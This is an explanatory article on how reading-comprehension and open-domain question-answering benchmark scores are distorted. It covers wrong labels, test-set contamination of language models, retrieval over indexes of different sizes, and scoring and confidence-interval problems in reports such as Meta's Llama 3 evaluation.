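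Vendrow and colleagues tested models available in January 2025. The models made an average of 56.2 errors on the 250 original SQuAD 2.0 questions and 9.9 on the 164 that remained after cleaning, so average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 94.0%. The remaining errors are more informative. OpenAI's o1, at its highest effort setting, made 5 errors on the cleaned questions and o3-mini made 35, a gap far too large to be due to chance even on 164 questions. These error counts are weak evidence about current models, but the faults in the original questions are still there.

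### What wrong labels do to a score

Adding questions doesn't correct for wrong labels. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, slightly more than in the table above, and a system answers 95% of questions correctly. If it never happens to give the wrong answer that a bad label requires, its expected score is

0.97 × 95% = 92.2%

| Test questions | Typical 95% interval | Contains the true 95%? |
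|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.9% to 97.4% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 90.5% to 93.8% | No |
| 10,000 | 91.6% to 92.7% | No |

The interval gets narrower around the wrong number. From about 340 questions onwards, it usually excludes the system's true accuracy.

Bad labels may not matter when both systems in a comparison lose the same share of their score to them. They matter more when scores are near 100%. If 3% of the questions have bad labels and a system is marked wrong on all of them, answering 99% of the rest correctly gives it a score of 96.0%, and three of the four points it appears to miss come from the bad labels.

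Wrong labels can also reverse a ranking. On a benchmark where 3% of the labels are wrong, system B scores 95.1% if it answers 98% of the correctly labelled questions correctly and matches none of the wrong labels. System C scores 0.97 × 97% + 0.03 × 50% = 95.6% if it answers 97% of the correctly labelled questions correctly and matches half of the wrong labels, perhaps because it learned the annotators' habits from the training set. C is worse at reading comprehension but scores higher, and a larger test would only make its lead look more convincing. No system can score above 97% on this benchmark without matching some of the wrong labels.

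Something like this may have happened on SQuAD 2.0. The best fine-tuned system of 2020 exactly matched a reference answer on 90.7% of the test questions, although about a third of the questions that Vendrow and colleagues sampled from the dataset were faulty. The general models averaged 77.5% on that sample, even with generous marking. The fine-tuned system had 130,319 training questions from which it could learn, for example, to decline nonsensical questions.

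### Test questions in a language model's training text

When a system learned only from a benchmark's training set, researchers could look for overlap by comparing two files. A general language model also learns from much of the public web, where a benchmark's development set, and often its test set, can be downloaded. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls it nearly inevitable that such a model will train on benchmark questions, and proposes releasing datasets in a form that models can't learn from.

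*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways that test questions, or similar ones, can enter a model's training data. A developer may collect the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Later training on questions and answers may include similar items, and some developers may add test questions on purpose to raise a score. A public split therefore no longer guarantees unseen questions, even if the benchmark's makers divided the data perfectly. A hidden test set like SQuAD's is safer, but only for scores measured on it.

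The most direct check for overlap is to search the training text for long word sequences from the test set, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 with 13-word sequences. *WinoWhat* (2025) notes that this requires the full training text, which outsiders rarely have, and can miss reworded questions.

Researchers can also look for leaked test items in what a model writes. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), Qin, Xie and colleagues gave four publicly available models several solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. If the model then reproduced a different test item word for word, they counted that item as leaked. For DROP, the match had to include the whole passage, the question and a reference answer.

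| Model | DROP items recited | DROP score | Score with recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 3.3% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 2.1% | 68.4% | 67.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 3.0% | 68.9% | 67.6% |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 1.9% | 68.7% | 67.3% |

On TriviaQA, no model recited more than 0.3% of the questions. Measured the same way, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, and counting its answers to those questions as wrong cut its score from 98.6% to 14.2%.

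The DROP matches are weaker evidence of overlap than the matching rule suggests. DROP has about 16 questions per passage, so the model's input often included the passage. A model that copied the passage and added an obvious question could then match a test item by chance. The similar rates for all four models fit this explanation. Qin and colleagues discount their matches on WinoGrande, a set of paired sentences, because a model can write one sentence of a pair after reading the other. The four models had similar rates on that benchmark too. Three of the four models also did worse on the DROP items they recited than on the rest. DeepSeek's model recited 3.3% of the items but lost only 1.4 points when these counted as wrong, so it had earned credit on fewer than half of them.

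The test could also have missed leaks because it let a model write at most 256 tokens after a DROP question, about the length of one passage. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not show that the training text was clean. Even so, an adjustment of 1.1 to 1.4 points is smaller than the ±2.6 points of uncertainty from clustering in a DROP score, and it does not change the order of the four models.

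Another test is to remove the passage. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine models HotpotQA questions without the text, and the models gave exactly the reference answer to between 26% and 41% of them. With the text, they scored between 57% and 71%. Fang and colleagues treat a correct answer without the text as a sign of leakage, but HotpotQA's facts come from Wikipedia, so a model may have learned them without training on the questions. Either way, part of the reading-comprehension score measures what the model learned before it was given the passage.

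They also reworded the questions without changing their meaning. Seven of the nine models did worse on HotpotQA, by 3 to 12 points, and two did better. On 2WikiMQA, a similar dataset, four models improved, one by 17 points. Memory of the original wording can't explain an improvement, so rewording must also make some questions easier or harder.

Fang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the key sentences in each text so that they contradicted the facts, for example by changing "Dubai" to "Mars". A model that answers from the text should give the new answer. HotpotQA scores fell by up to 30%, and by less when the replacement answer was chosen at random. This suggests that models often rely on what they learned in training, although a rewritten sentence may also conflict with the rest of its text, which would confuse a careful reader too.

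Contamination would be less worrying if strong models did equally well on newly written questions. Systems up to 2020 mostly kept their scores and ranking on SQuAD questions re-collected using new Wikipedia text. But those systems had no access to SQuAD's hidden test questions, so the experiment is a weak check on models that may have trained on the test set.

The closest evidence for current models comes from programming. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 coding tasks and on altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both still solved most of the altered tasks, and Kimi stayed ahead. The original scores therefore ranked the two models correctly but overstated how well they would do on unfamiliar work. Some of the drop may have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder.

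## Experiments that change how much text must be searched

Researchers can keep a benchmark's questions and change how much text a system has to search for the answers. A score on questions that come with their paragraph mostly measures reading. If the system has to find the paragraph in an encyclopedia, the score also measures search and is usually much lower.

### SQuAD without its paragraphs

*Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) presents DrQA, a system with two parts. The retriever picks five of 5,075,182 Wikipedia articles by comparing their words and word pairs with those in the question, giving rare ones more weight. The reader, a neural network trained on SQuAD, searches the paragraphs of those articles and returns the span with the highest score. Chen and colleagues tested DrQA on the 10,570 questions in SQuAD 1.1's development set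 with three amounts of text.

| Text for each question | Exact match |
|---|---|
| The right paragraph | 69.5% |
| The right article | 49.4% |
| All of Wikipedia | 27.1% |

Training the reader on additional questions from other datasets raised the last figure to 29.8%.

Part of the drop comes from the questions, which SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote while looking at a paragraph. In *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, Clark and Gardner (2017) labelled 500 random questions from the SQuAD training set. They judged that 67.4% made sense on their own and 22.6% made sense only to someone who knew the article's title, such as "What individual is the school named after?" The remaining 10% needed the paragraph itself, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?" *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) also calls SQuAD a poor fit for open-domain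 work for this reason.

These shares limit how much of the drop the questions can explain. Suppose DrQA's reader does equally well on all three kinds of question when it has the right paragraph, and gets every context-dependent question wrong when it searches Wikipedia. The 32.6% of questions that depend on context would then cost

0.326 × 69.5 ≈ 22.7 points

That is a little over half of the 42.4-point drop, so the other 20 points or so must come from search and from having more text to read.

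Later systems did better on the same task. In *Dense X Retrieval* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the best combination of retriever and reader answered 40.4% of SQuAD questions from Wikipedia. If a third of the questions make no sense without their source, that score equals about 60% of the remaining questions.

### Finding the text and reading it

A simple calculation separates the two steps. If search finds the right text for 70% of questions, and the reader answers 90% of questions correctly when it has that text, the overall score is

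0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

Out of 100 questions, the system gets 30 wrong because search fails and 7 wrong because the reader makes a mistake. Raising search success from 70% to 80% would add 9 points, while a perfect reader would add only 7.

The product is correct only under certain assumptions:

- The system never answers correctly when search fails. A language model may know the answer already. If it gets 40% of the other 30 questions right from memory, the overall score is 75%.
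- The reader does as well with retrieved text as with supplied text. Retrieved text usually includes irrelevant passages, and if these lower its accuracy to 80%, the overall score is 56%.
- Search success is unrelated to how hard a question is to read. If search mostly succeeds on easy questions, the reader's accuracy on those will be above the 90% that it gets on all questions.

The first assumption is easy to drop. If R is the share of questions for which search succeeds, A the accuracy on those questions and M the accuracy on the rest, then

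overall score = R × A + (1 − R) × M

Multiplying a system's retrieval rate by its reading score can greatly overestimate its actual score. For 77.8% of SQuAD questions, the answer appeared somewhere in the five articles that DrQA retrieved. Multiplying this by DrQA's 69.5% reading score predicts 54.1%, twice the actual score. Using the 49.4% that DrQA scored when given the right article predicts 38.4%, which is still 11 points too high.

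Some of those 11 points probably come from reading five articles instead of one. The 77.8% also overstates how often the search succeeds, because an answer can occur in a text that does not answer the question. For example, one SQuAD question asks how many provinces the Ottoman Empire had in the 17th century, and the answer, 32, appears in many Wikipedia articles.

### Ten paragraphs or all of Wikipedia

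HotpotQA's two settings give a cleaner comparison because its crowdworkers had to use full names in their questions, so most of the questions are clear without the source text. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) tested one system on the same 7,405 development questions in both settings. In the distractor setting, the system read the ten supplied paragraphs. In the fullwiki setting, it read the ten highest-ranked results from a search of more than five million opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. The table also includes a test with only the two paragraphs needed to answer each question.

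| Paragraphs the system read | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The two needed | 48.4% | 63.6% |
| The two needed and eight others | 44.4% | 58.3% |
| Ten from a search of Wikipedia | 24.7% | 34.4% |

Adding eight irrelevant paragraphs lowered F1 by about 5 points, and having to search for the paragraphs lowered it by another 24. Only about 56% of the needed paragraphs were among the top ten search results.

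When systems had to search more text, how far F1 fell depended heavily on the type of question. Some HotpotQA questions compare two things, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Both names are in the question, so the paragraphs are easy to find, and F1 fell only from 55.1% to 50.7%. Other questions leave out a name that the system needs. One asks which team the most valuable player of a 2015 basketball tournament plays for. The system has to find the tournament's paragraph to learn that the player is Buddy Hield before it can look up his team. On questions of this kind, F1 fell from 59.1% to 30.4%.

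The gap between the two settings remained large with a better reader. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) tested a BERT model that read each paragraph separately. It scored 67.1% F1 in the distractor setting and 38.1% in the fullwiki setting, a drop of 29 points. The distractor score suggests that most HotpotQA questions don't require combining two paragraphs when there are only ten to choose from. For example, a question may ask for a person with two properties when only one of the ten paragraphs mentions a plausible person. *LakeQA* (2026), which introduces a benchmark over a much larger collection of data, describes HotpotQA's distractor setting as a test of robustness and its fullwiki setting as a test of retrieval.

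Better search raised fullwiki scores a great deal. *LongRAG* (Jiang, Ma and Chen, 2024) lists trained systems from 2021 and 2023 that reached 68.1% and 68.2% exact match. The paper's own system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o without any training on HotpotQA, scored 64.3% under a slightly modified exact-match rule. All three are about 16 to 20 points above the 48.4% that Yang and colleagues' system got when given only the two needed paragraphs. Models have improved since 2024, so a system today could probably score higher.

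Part of GPT-4o's 64.3% score may come from memory. GPT-4 Turbo, a related model, answered 42.4% of the same questions correctly with no text. The retriever in Jiang and colleagues' system found both needed paragraphs for 74.7% of the questions. If GPT-4o never answered from memory, it got 86% of those questions right (64.3 / 74.7). If it got 42.4% of the other questions right from memory, its accuracy with the right text was only about 72%. Both cases give the same overall score, so a general model's reading ability is hard to infer from its open-domain score.

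### More paragraphs from the same article

DrQA scored 20 points lower when given the whole article that contained the answer than when given only the paragraph that contained it. Clark and Gardner traced much of this kind of loss to how the reading models were trained.

A reader of this type scores every possible answer span, then converts the scores within each paragraph into probabilities. These depend only on the differences between scores, so two spans with scores of 2 and 0 get probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do two spans with scores of 12 and 10. Training therefore doesn't make scores from different paragraphs comparable. If the right answer scores 2 in its paragraph and a wrong one scores 12 in another, the system will return the wrong one.

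Readers trained only on paragraphs that contain the answer never learn to give low scores to irrelevant ones. Asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, Clark and Gardner's reader scored the correct "1,100" lower than "1,160,000", a number of square miles in another paragraph.

Shared normalisation trains the reader on several paragraphs from an article at once, including some without an answer, and calculates answer probabilities over all of them together. A high score in an irrelevant paragraph then lowers the probability of the right answer, so the reader learns not to give such scores.

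"Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension" tested how the amount of text searched affects scores on SQuAD. It ranked each article's paragraphs by how well their words matched the question, then gave the model increasing numbers of them. The model without shared normalisation got worse after two paragraphs. The model with it improved up to 15 paragraphs, where it scored 72.4% F1 and 64.1% exact match. When given the right paragraph, the model with shared normalisation scored 80.2% F1, about half a point below the model without it.

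SQuAD omits some paragraphs from each article, and Clark and Gardner's test used only the paragraphs that remained. When Clark and Gardner switched to full articles downloaded on a different date, as in the DrQA experiment, exact match fell from 64.1% to 59.1%. Some articles had changed since the crowdworkers wrote the questions, so a few answers may have disappeared. The score was still about 10 points higher than DrQA's.

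On the web version of TriviaQA, even the ordinary reader improved with more paragraphs, but its F1 dropped again when Clark and Gardner pooled paragraphs from all the pages that a search had found for a question. More text can therefore raise a score by making it more likely that the text includes the answer, as long as the reader can ignore the rest.

### Why a larger index is harder to search

An index is a collection of texts stored in a form that a retriever can search. A larger index contains more texts that resemble the right one. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, express this as a formula. If each wrong text has a probability p of ranking above the right one, and these events are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so in an index of n texts is

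1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)

If p is one in ten million, the probability is 0.1% for an index of 10,000 texts, 9.5% for one million and 59% for 8.8 million.

Reimers and Gurevych tested two kinds of retriever. BM25, an older standard formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then ranks passages by how closely their vectors match the direction of the question's vector.

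The experiment used 6,980 questions from MS MARCO's development set. The index first held only the 7,433 passages labelled as relevant to one of these questions, and the researchers then added random MS MARCO passages. A retriever scored 100 on a question if it ranked the relevant passage first, 50 if second, 33 if third, and so on down to 10 for tenth and 0 below that. The table gives the average score. Both dense retrievers trained on questions paired with right and wrong passages, but only one also trained on "hard" wrong passages, which share many words with the question.

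| Passages in the index | BM25 | Dense, without hard passages | Dense, with hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 79.9 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| 100,000 | 63.9 | 71.1 | 79.4 |
| 1 million | 40.1 | 42.2 | 56.1 |
| 8.8 million | 17.6 | 17.3 | 28.6 |

All three scores fell by more than two thirds, though the questions stayed the same. The dense retriever without hard passages led BM25 by 9 points on the smallest index but had no lead on the largest. A retriever that does better than another on a small index may therefore not do better on a large one. Dense retrievers with shorter vectors did slightly worse, because shorter vectors can differ in fewer directions.

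Some of the drop may come from incomplete labelling. Most MS MARCO questions have only one passage labelled as relevant, but other passages may answer the question equally well. A retriever that ranks one of these first loses points for a correct result, and a larger index contains more of them.

To rule out correct passages without a label as the cause of errors, Reimers and Gurevych built an index from the relevant passages and up to 100 million strings of random letters, which can't answer a question. BM25 never ranked a random string above the relevant passage. The dense retriever with hard passages did so for 2.1% of questions when the index had 100,000 strings and for 7.0% when it had 100 million. DPR made this error more often, for up to 12.1% of a set of Natural Questions, when each random string had the title of a real Wikipedia article. Dense retrievers therefore make more real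 mistakes as an index grows. The test does little to explain BM25's steep drop on real passages, which must come from some mixture of similar but wrong passages and correct ones without a label.

### The growth of MS MARCO's collection

MS MARCO's labels are incomplete because, for each question, a crowdworker hired by Microsoft looked only at the passages Bing returned for it and marked those that helped to answer it. The searchable collection combines the passages for all of the million or so questions, 8.8 million in total, so a passage returned for one question may also answer another without being labelled for it. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track*, call the labels "highly incomplete" but found that ranking retrievers by them gives similar results to using the much fuller judgments of NIST's assessors. The labels are thus more trustworthy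 for comparing systems than for measuring how often a system finds a good passage.

For the 2021 edition of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems, the organisers replaced the collection with one of 138 million passages, nearly 16 times as many. They found 2.7 million of the original web pages still online, added 9.2 million others, and used software to select the best passages from each page. A new passage received an old passage's label if both came from the same web address and had similar enough text. NIST's assessors judged new results for only 53 questions in the passage task. Craswell and colleagues say the growth raised doubts about whether those judgments, and the labels carried over from the old collection, were complete.

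The new collection may not be 16 times as hard to search, because many of the added passages may be easy to rule out. The old collection included only passages that Bing had returned for one of the million questions, possibly a test question. According to *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025), one aim of the new collection was to include documents that were not relevant to any question.

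Incomplete labels matter less for question answering. Exact match gives credit for the right answer regardless of which passage it came from, so additional passages containing that answer can only help. A larger collection may therefore raise a score if most of the added text is useful.

### Short and long retrieval units

The makers of an open-domain system must also decide how to cut up the text. A common choice, which DPR made popular, is passages of 100 words. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of dividing the same copy of Wikipedia:

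- 41 million passages, with an average of 58.5 words
- 114 million sentences, with an average of 21 words
- 257 million propositions, with an average of 11.2 words

A proposition is a single fact, written so that it makes sense alone. For example, a sentence about how far "the tower" leans is rewritten to name the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A language model rewrote all of Wikipedia as propositions. In a manual check of 445 of them, 1.3% contained information that the source passage did not fully support, and 3.1% did not make sense alone.

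The experiment tested four dense retrievers on five question sets, including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD. When a retriever found a proposition, the system looked up the passage it came from, so the reader model always received passages. The table gives averages over the five sets for a passage index and a proposition index. On average, a sentence index scored between the two.

| Retriever | Trained on labelled pairs of questions and passages? | Answer in top 5 passages, by passage → by proposition | Exact match with 20 passages, by passage → by proposition |
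|---|---|---|---|
| SimCSE | No | 34.3% → 46.3% | 24.9% → 32.4% |
| Contriever | No | 43.0% → 52.7% | 33.7% → 38.7% |
| DPR | Yes | 57.3% → 59.9% | 36.6% → 38.8% |
| GTR | Yes | 65.2% → 68.0% | 40.5% → 42.6% |

Every retriever did better with the proposition index than with the passage index, even though the proposition index has six times as many entries. The difficulty of searching a large index therefore depends on both the number of entries and whether the additional entries bring in new text that competes with the right passage.

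Searching propositions instead of passages raised exact match by about 2 points for the stronger retrievers, compared with 5.0 and 7.5 points for the weaker ones. DPR, which was trained on Natural Questions, did not improve on that dataset, scoring 45.6% with passages and 45.2% with propositions. On a set of questions about little-known people and places, which it was not trained on, its score rose from 29.7% to 36.0%.

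In LongRAG, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues combined related Wikipedia articles into groups of about 4,000 tokens or more, reducing the index from 22 million passages to 600,000 groups. The table shows how often the retrieved text contained the answer to a question from the open-domain version of Natural Questions.

| Unit | Units retrieved | Average tokens to read | Answer in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
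| 100-word passage | 1 | 130 | 52.2% |
| 100-word passage | 100 | 14,000 | 89.9% |
| 100-word passage | 200 | 28,000 | 91.3% |
| Article | 1 | 4,000 | 69.5% |
| Article | 10 | 34,000 | 88.1% |
| Group of articles | 1 | 6,000 | 71.7% |
| Group of articles | 4 | 25,000 | 86.3% |
| Group of articles | 8 | 50,000 | 88.5% |

One passage contained the answer 52.2% of the time and one group 71.7%, an increase that Jiang and colleagues emphasise. But the group has over 40 times as much text, and a longer text is more likely to contain the answer, even by chance. When the amount of text was similar, short passages did better, with 200 passages containing the answer 91.3% of the time and four groups 86.3%.

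The argument for long units is that the reader uses them better. In a test on 200 questions per dataset, exact match was higher with long units, probably because they contain fewer misleading fragments and keep each fact in its context. For every unit type, scores stopped improving or fell once the reader had about 30,000 tokens, even when more text was more likely to contain the answer. With passages, this happened between 100 and 200 passages. With only 200 questions, the standard error of a score near 60% is 3.5 points, so the turning points are uncertain.

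LongRAG still relies on short pieces for its search, ranking each group by its best-matching chunk of 512 tokens. With a model that can turn long texts into vectors, the top-ranked group contained the answer 54.2% of the time when each 4,000-token chunk had its own vector, and 23.4% of the time when each group had a single vector.

### Different versions of Wikipedia

The amount of text in "all of Wikipedia" depends on how it is prepared. The DPR collection has 3.2 million articles because it leaves out those with fewer than 100 words, and it has no tables, lists or information boxes. In *Pre-processing Matters!*, Tamber, Pradeep and Lin (2023) prepared the same download of Wikipedia in five other ways, four of which used overlapping passages of six or eight whole sentences. They trained a new DPR retriever and a new Fusion-in-Decoder reader for each version so that neither was at a disadvantage.

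| Text included | Passage | Passages | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article text | 100 words | 24.0 million | 51.1% | 70.4% |
| Article text | 6 sentences | 34.0 million | 52.4% | 70.7% |
| Article text | 8 sentences | 25.6 million | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Text, tables, lists and boxes | 6 sentences | 76.7 million | 54.8% | 71.8% |
| Text, tables, lists and boxes | 8 sentences | 57.1 million | 55.0% | 72.3% |

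The largest collections gave the best scores, probably because some answers appear only in a table or box. If two systems disagree on 15% of the 3,610 Natural Questions test questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 1.8 points. The 3.9-point gap between the first and last rows is larger than this, but the gap between six and eight sentences is too small to mean much. A published improvement of a point or two on Natural Questions may therefore come from a different copy of Wikipedia rather than a better model.

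Tamber and colleagues also found that the best search method depends on the benchmark. With 100-word passages, BM25 put the answer in the top 20 results for 63.8% of the questions in Natural Questions, and their best dense retriever did so for 80.0%. On SQuAD, BM25 reached 70.4% and the dense retriever 57.7%. SQuAD's crowdworkers often reused words from the paragraph, which makes word matching unusually effective. The dense retriever was also trained on the other datasets but not on SQuAD. Combining the two rankings usually worked better than using either alone, and raised the best Natural Questions score to 55.8%.

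### Reading long documents whole

Language models that accept very long inputs can skip the search when the source is a single document. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) puts their limits at between hundreds of thousands and over a million tokens, enough for most of the 60,000-token stories in NarrativeQA. It concludes that reading everything works better when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval works better when the evidence is in a few places and the search is accurate. Reading everything also takes more computation. In the standard design, computation grows with the square of the input length, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computation.

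The paper also warns that these models perform worse in practice than on controlled benchmarks, because good long texts for training and testing are scarce.

Jiang and colleagues measured how adding documents to the input affects the F1 score on two small collections, one of 416 scientific papers and the other of 150 long documents of various kinds. The table gives the score for each number of whole documents.

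| Collection | 1 document | 2 documents | 5 documents | 10 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qasper (scientific papers) | 26.3% | 25.9% | 23.9% | 21.6% |
| MultiFieldQA (mixed documents) | 49.4% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |

Each question is about one document. On Qasper, every paper added after the top search result lowered the score. On MultiFieldQA, five documents worked better than one, presumably because the right one was often not ranked first. Qasper has only 371 test questions and MultiFieldQA only 150, so differences of a point or two are not reliable.

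The size of the effect also depends on the model used. When Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same long inputs from Natural Questions, GPT-4o did best, four other commercial models were close behind, and the open model DeepSeek-V2-Chat scored much lower.

NarrativeQA also pairs the same questions with different amounts of text, either a summary or the full story. *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a survey, describes the summary version as somewhat less challenging. The best published scores mentioned earlier are consistent with this, but they come from different systems. Crowdworkers wrote the questions from the summaries, so a summary is sure to contain the facts in a compact form, often in similar words. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects this advantage as well as the length of the stories.

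## How scores are reported in practice

Reports of benchmark scores often omit the question count, the split and the text setting. Miller noted in 2024 that reports of question-answering scores rarely gave error bars, and named Meta's report on its Llama 3 models as a recent exception. Meta also published its test settings, so the Llama 3 scores are easier to check than most.

### The Llama 3 scores

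*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and post-trained models, which Meta trained further to follow instructions. Meta tested the pretrained models' reading comprehension with SQuAD 2.0, QuAC and RACE, and put DROP under maths and reasoning. It published the evaluation settings separately, in *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*. The table combines both sources for the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

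| Benchmark | Portion | Questions | Solved examples in the prompt | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | Development | 11,873 | 1, plus earlier answers on the passage | Exact match | 81.8% ± 0.7 |
| QuAC | Not given | about 7,350 | 1 | F1 | 53.6% ± 1.1 |
| RACE | Not given | about 4,900 | 0 | Accuracy | 58.1% ± 1.4 |
| DROP | Development | 9,536 | 3 | F1 | 84.8% ± 0.7 |

Meta's page names the portion for DROP but not for SQuAD. The width of the interval gives it away, because the usual formula can be turned round to find the number of questions:

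n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / h²

Here s is the score and h is half the width of the interval. Allowing for rounding, 81.8% ± 0.7 requires between about 10,200 and 13,500 questions, which fits SQuAD 2.0's development set (11,873) but not its test set (8,862). The method can't identify the split used for QuAC or RACE, because each has development and test sets of almost the same size, but it shows that Meta used all of RACE and not just the high-school part.

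The SQuAD prompts contained more help than "one example" suggests, because each included the correct answers to all earlier questions on the same passage. A model answering the fifth question therefore had four samples of how crowdworkers had answered questions on that passage. This probably raises exact match, which depends on matching their wording.

Meta also published two different SQuAD scores for the 405B model. The report gives 81.8%, but the model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives 89.3%, a difference of more than ten times the half-width of the interval. The report's figure may be a copying mistake, since it is identical to the one for the 70B model. Both documents give the same scores for QuAC and DROP.

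The RACE score is low for a different reason, which is probably the test format more than the model's reading ability. Llama 3 405B scored 58.1% with no examples, and Meta took the option letter the model rated most probable as its answer. XLNet, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 81.75% after fine-tuning on RACE's training questions. The 405B model also scored slightly below the 70B model's 59.0%, despite being nearly six times as large.

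### Older benchmarks and their replacements

Models had reached the ceiling of SQuAD 1.1 by 2019, when XLNet scored 95.1% F1, well above the 86.8% that Rajpurkar and colleagues had measured for crowdworkers. Scores on DROP are now close to its ceiling. LLM Reference, a site that tracks published scores, lists DROP scores for seven models, from 66.0% to 89.1%. The highest is DeepSeek's own figure for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from 2025, measured by F1 with three solved examples. Vendrow and colleagues found faults in about a sixth of the DROP questions they audited, so a better model has little room to score above 89%.

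QuAC and RACE are far from their ceilings in Meta's results, but Meta dropped them too when it tested its post-trained models. None of the four older sets is on that list. In their place are three tests of long inputs:

- ZeroSCROLLS, a collection that includes questions about long stories and scientific papers
- InfiniteBench, which includes questions about very long English texts
- Needle-in-a-Haystack, which hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it

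Meta allowed inputs of about 131,000 tokens in these tests, more than twice the length of a typical NarrativeQA story.

The replacement benchmarks usually have fewer questions. Meta also tested its pretrained models on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long texts, and the 70B model scored 82.8% ± 1.6. That interval implies roughly 2,000 to 2,300 questions, about a fifth as many as in SQuAD 2.0's development set.

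Other developers kept using DROP for longer but counted it as a reasoning test. According to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides, the Tülu 3 team listed it under reasoning in the summer of 2024 and used a mix of prompts with and without examples across its benchmarks.

Some recent systems write reports from many texts instead of answering questions about one. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) evaluates such a system on four benchmarks, none of which is a traditional reading-comprehension set. One has 100 tasks, and another has 9,430 criteria, each of which a report meets only if it contains a required fact or inference. Both tasks and criteria could be counted as "items", but criteria applied to the same report form a cluster, like questions on one passage.

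The 100-task benchmark uses a grading protocol called RACE, which scores a report's comprehensiveness, depth, readability and compliance with instructions. The protocol is unrelated to the exam dataset RACE, so a "RACE score" in a 2026 report may not be a reading-comprehension score.

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why the company replaced every benchmark on its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. Some scores no longer reflected general ability because developers had included the benchmarks in their fine-tuning data, and some benchmarks contained errors. The six new benchmarks include MuSR, which asks questions about invented stories of roughly a thousand words, but no traditional reading-comprehension set.

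### Two problems with Llama 3's intervals

Meta calculated its confidence intervals with the standard formula for right-or-wrong answers. It acknowledged that scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, because they are limited to between 0% and 100%, but reported that preliminary resampling tests supported the bell-curve approximation for right-or-wrong measures. It warned that the intervals are a lower bound on the real variation, because the choice of questions is only one source of it.

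Miller criticizes the intervals as too narrow because they treat questions that share a passage as independent. On DROP, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was 3.05 times the ordinary one, and applying that ratio would widen Meta's ±0.7 to about ±2.2. On the high-school part of RACE, the ratio was 1.10, so Meta's ±1.4 would barely change. Resampling individual questions rather than whole passages can't reveal the problem, because it also treats the questions as independent.

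Intervals for F1, by contrast, are too wide when they are calculated with the right-or-wrong formula, because partial credit makes scores vary less than that formula assumes. Many answers on QuAC earn partial credit because they are often long spans. If individual F1 scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an interval calculated from their variance would be about ±0.7 instead of Meta's ±1.1.

Both criticisms apply to QuAC, which has about seven questions per section. A correlation of 0.1 between scores on questions about the same section would widen the interval from ±0.7 to about ±0.8, still narrower than Meta's. A correlation of 0.5 would widen it to ±1.3. Nobody can tell whether Meta's interval for QuAC is too wide or too narrow without the scores on individual questions.

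Meta's tables also print the best score in each group in bold, even when the lead is tiny. On RACE, the bold score is Mixtral 8x22B's 59.2%, a lead of about 10 questions over Llama 3 70B's 59.0%.

Miller's proposed table would put the numbers of questions and clusters beside each benchmark, with the standard error in parentheses under each score. A second table would give the difference between two models, its interval, and the correlation between their scores. With the correlation r, a reader can calculate the error of a paired comparison without having the individual answers:

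SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

### Different numbers under one name

A score can also depend on the software that marks the answers. In its 2023 post *Open LLM Leaderboard*, Hugging Face reported that when it added DROP to its ranking, most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including models that did well on everything else.

One cause was how the code handled numbers. It converted the reference answer "10" to "10.0" and was supposed to do the same to the model's answer. But if the model started a new line after "10" and went on to write another passage, the code treated "10" and the next word as one item, which it couldn't convert to a number. The model's "10" then didn't match the reference "10.0", so a correct answer scored zero.

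Fixing that step alone would not have been enough. In Hugging Face's example, the output continued past the answer, so the scorer compared seven distinct words and numbers with a single reference number. Even if the "10" had matched, precision would have been 1/7 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.25.

The other cause was that the software cut off a model's output at the first full stop. An answer of 12.25 became 12, and no model got any decimal answer right. The rule also lowered the scores of models that imitated the format of the examples. After giving the answer, they started a new line and began inventing the next question, and the software counted everything up to the next full stop as part of the answer.

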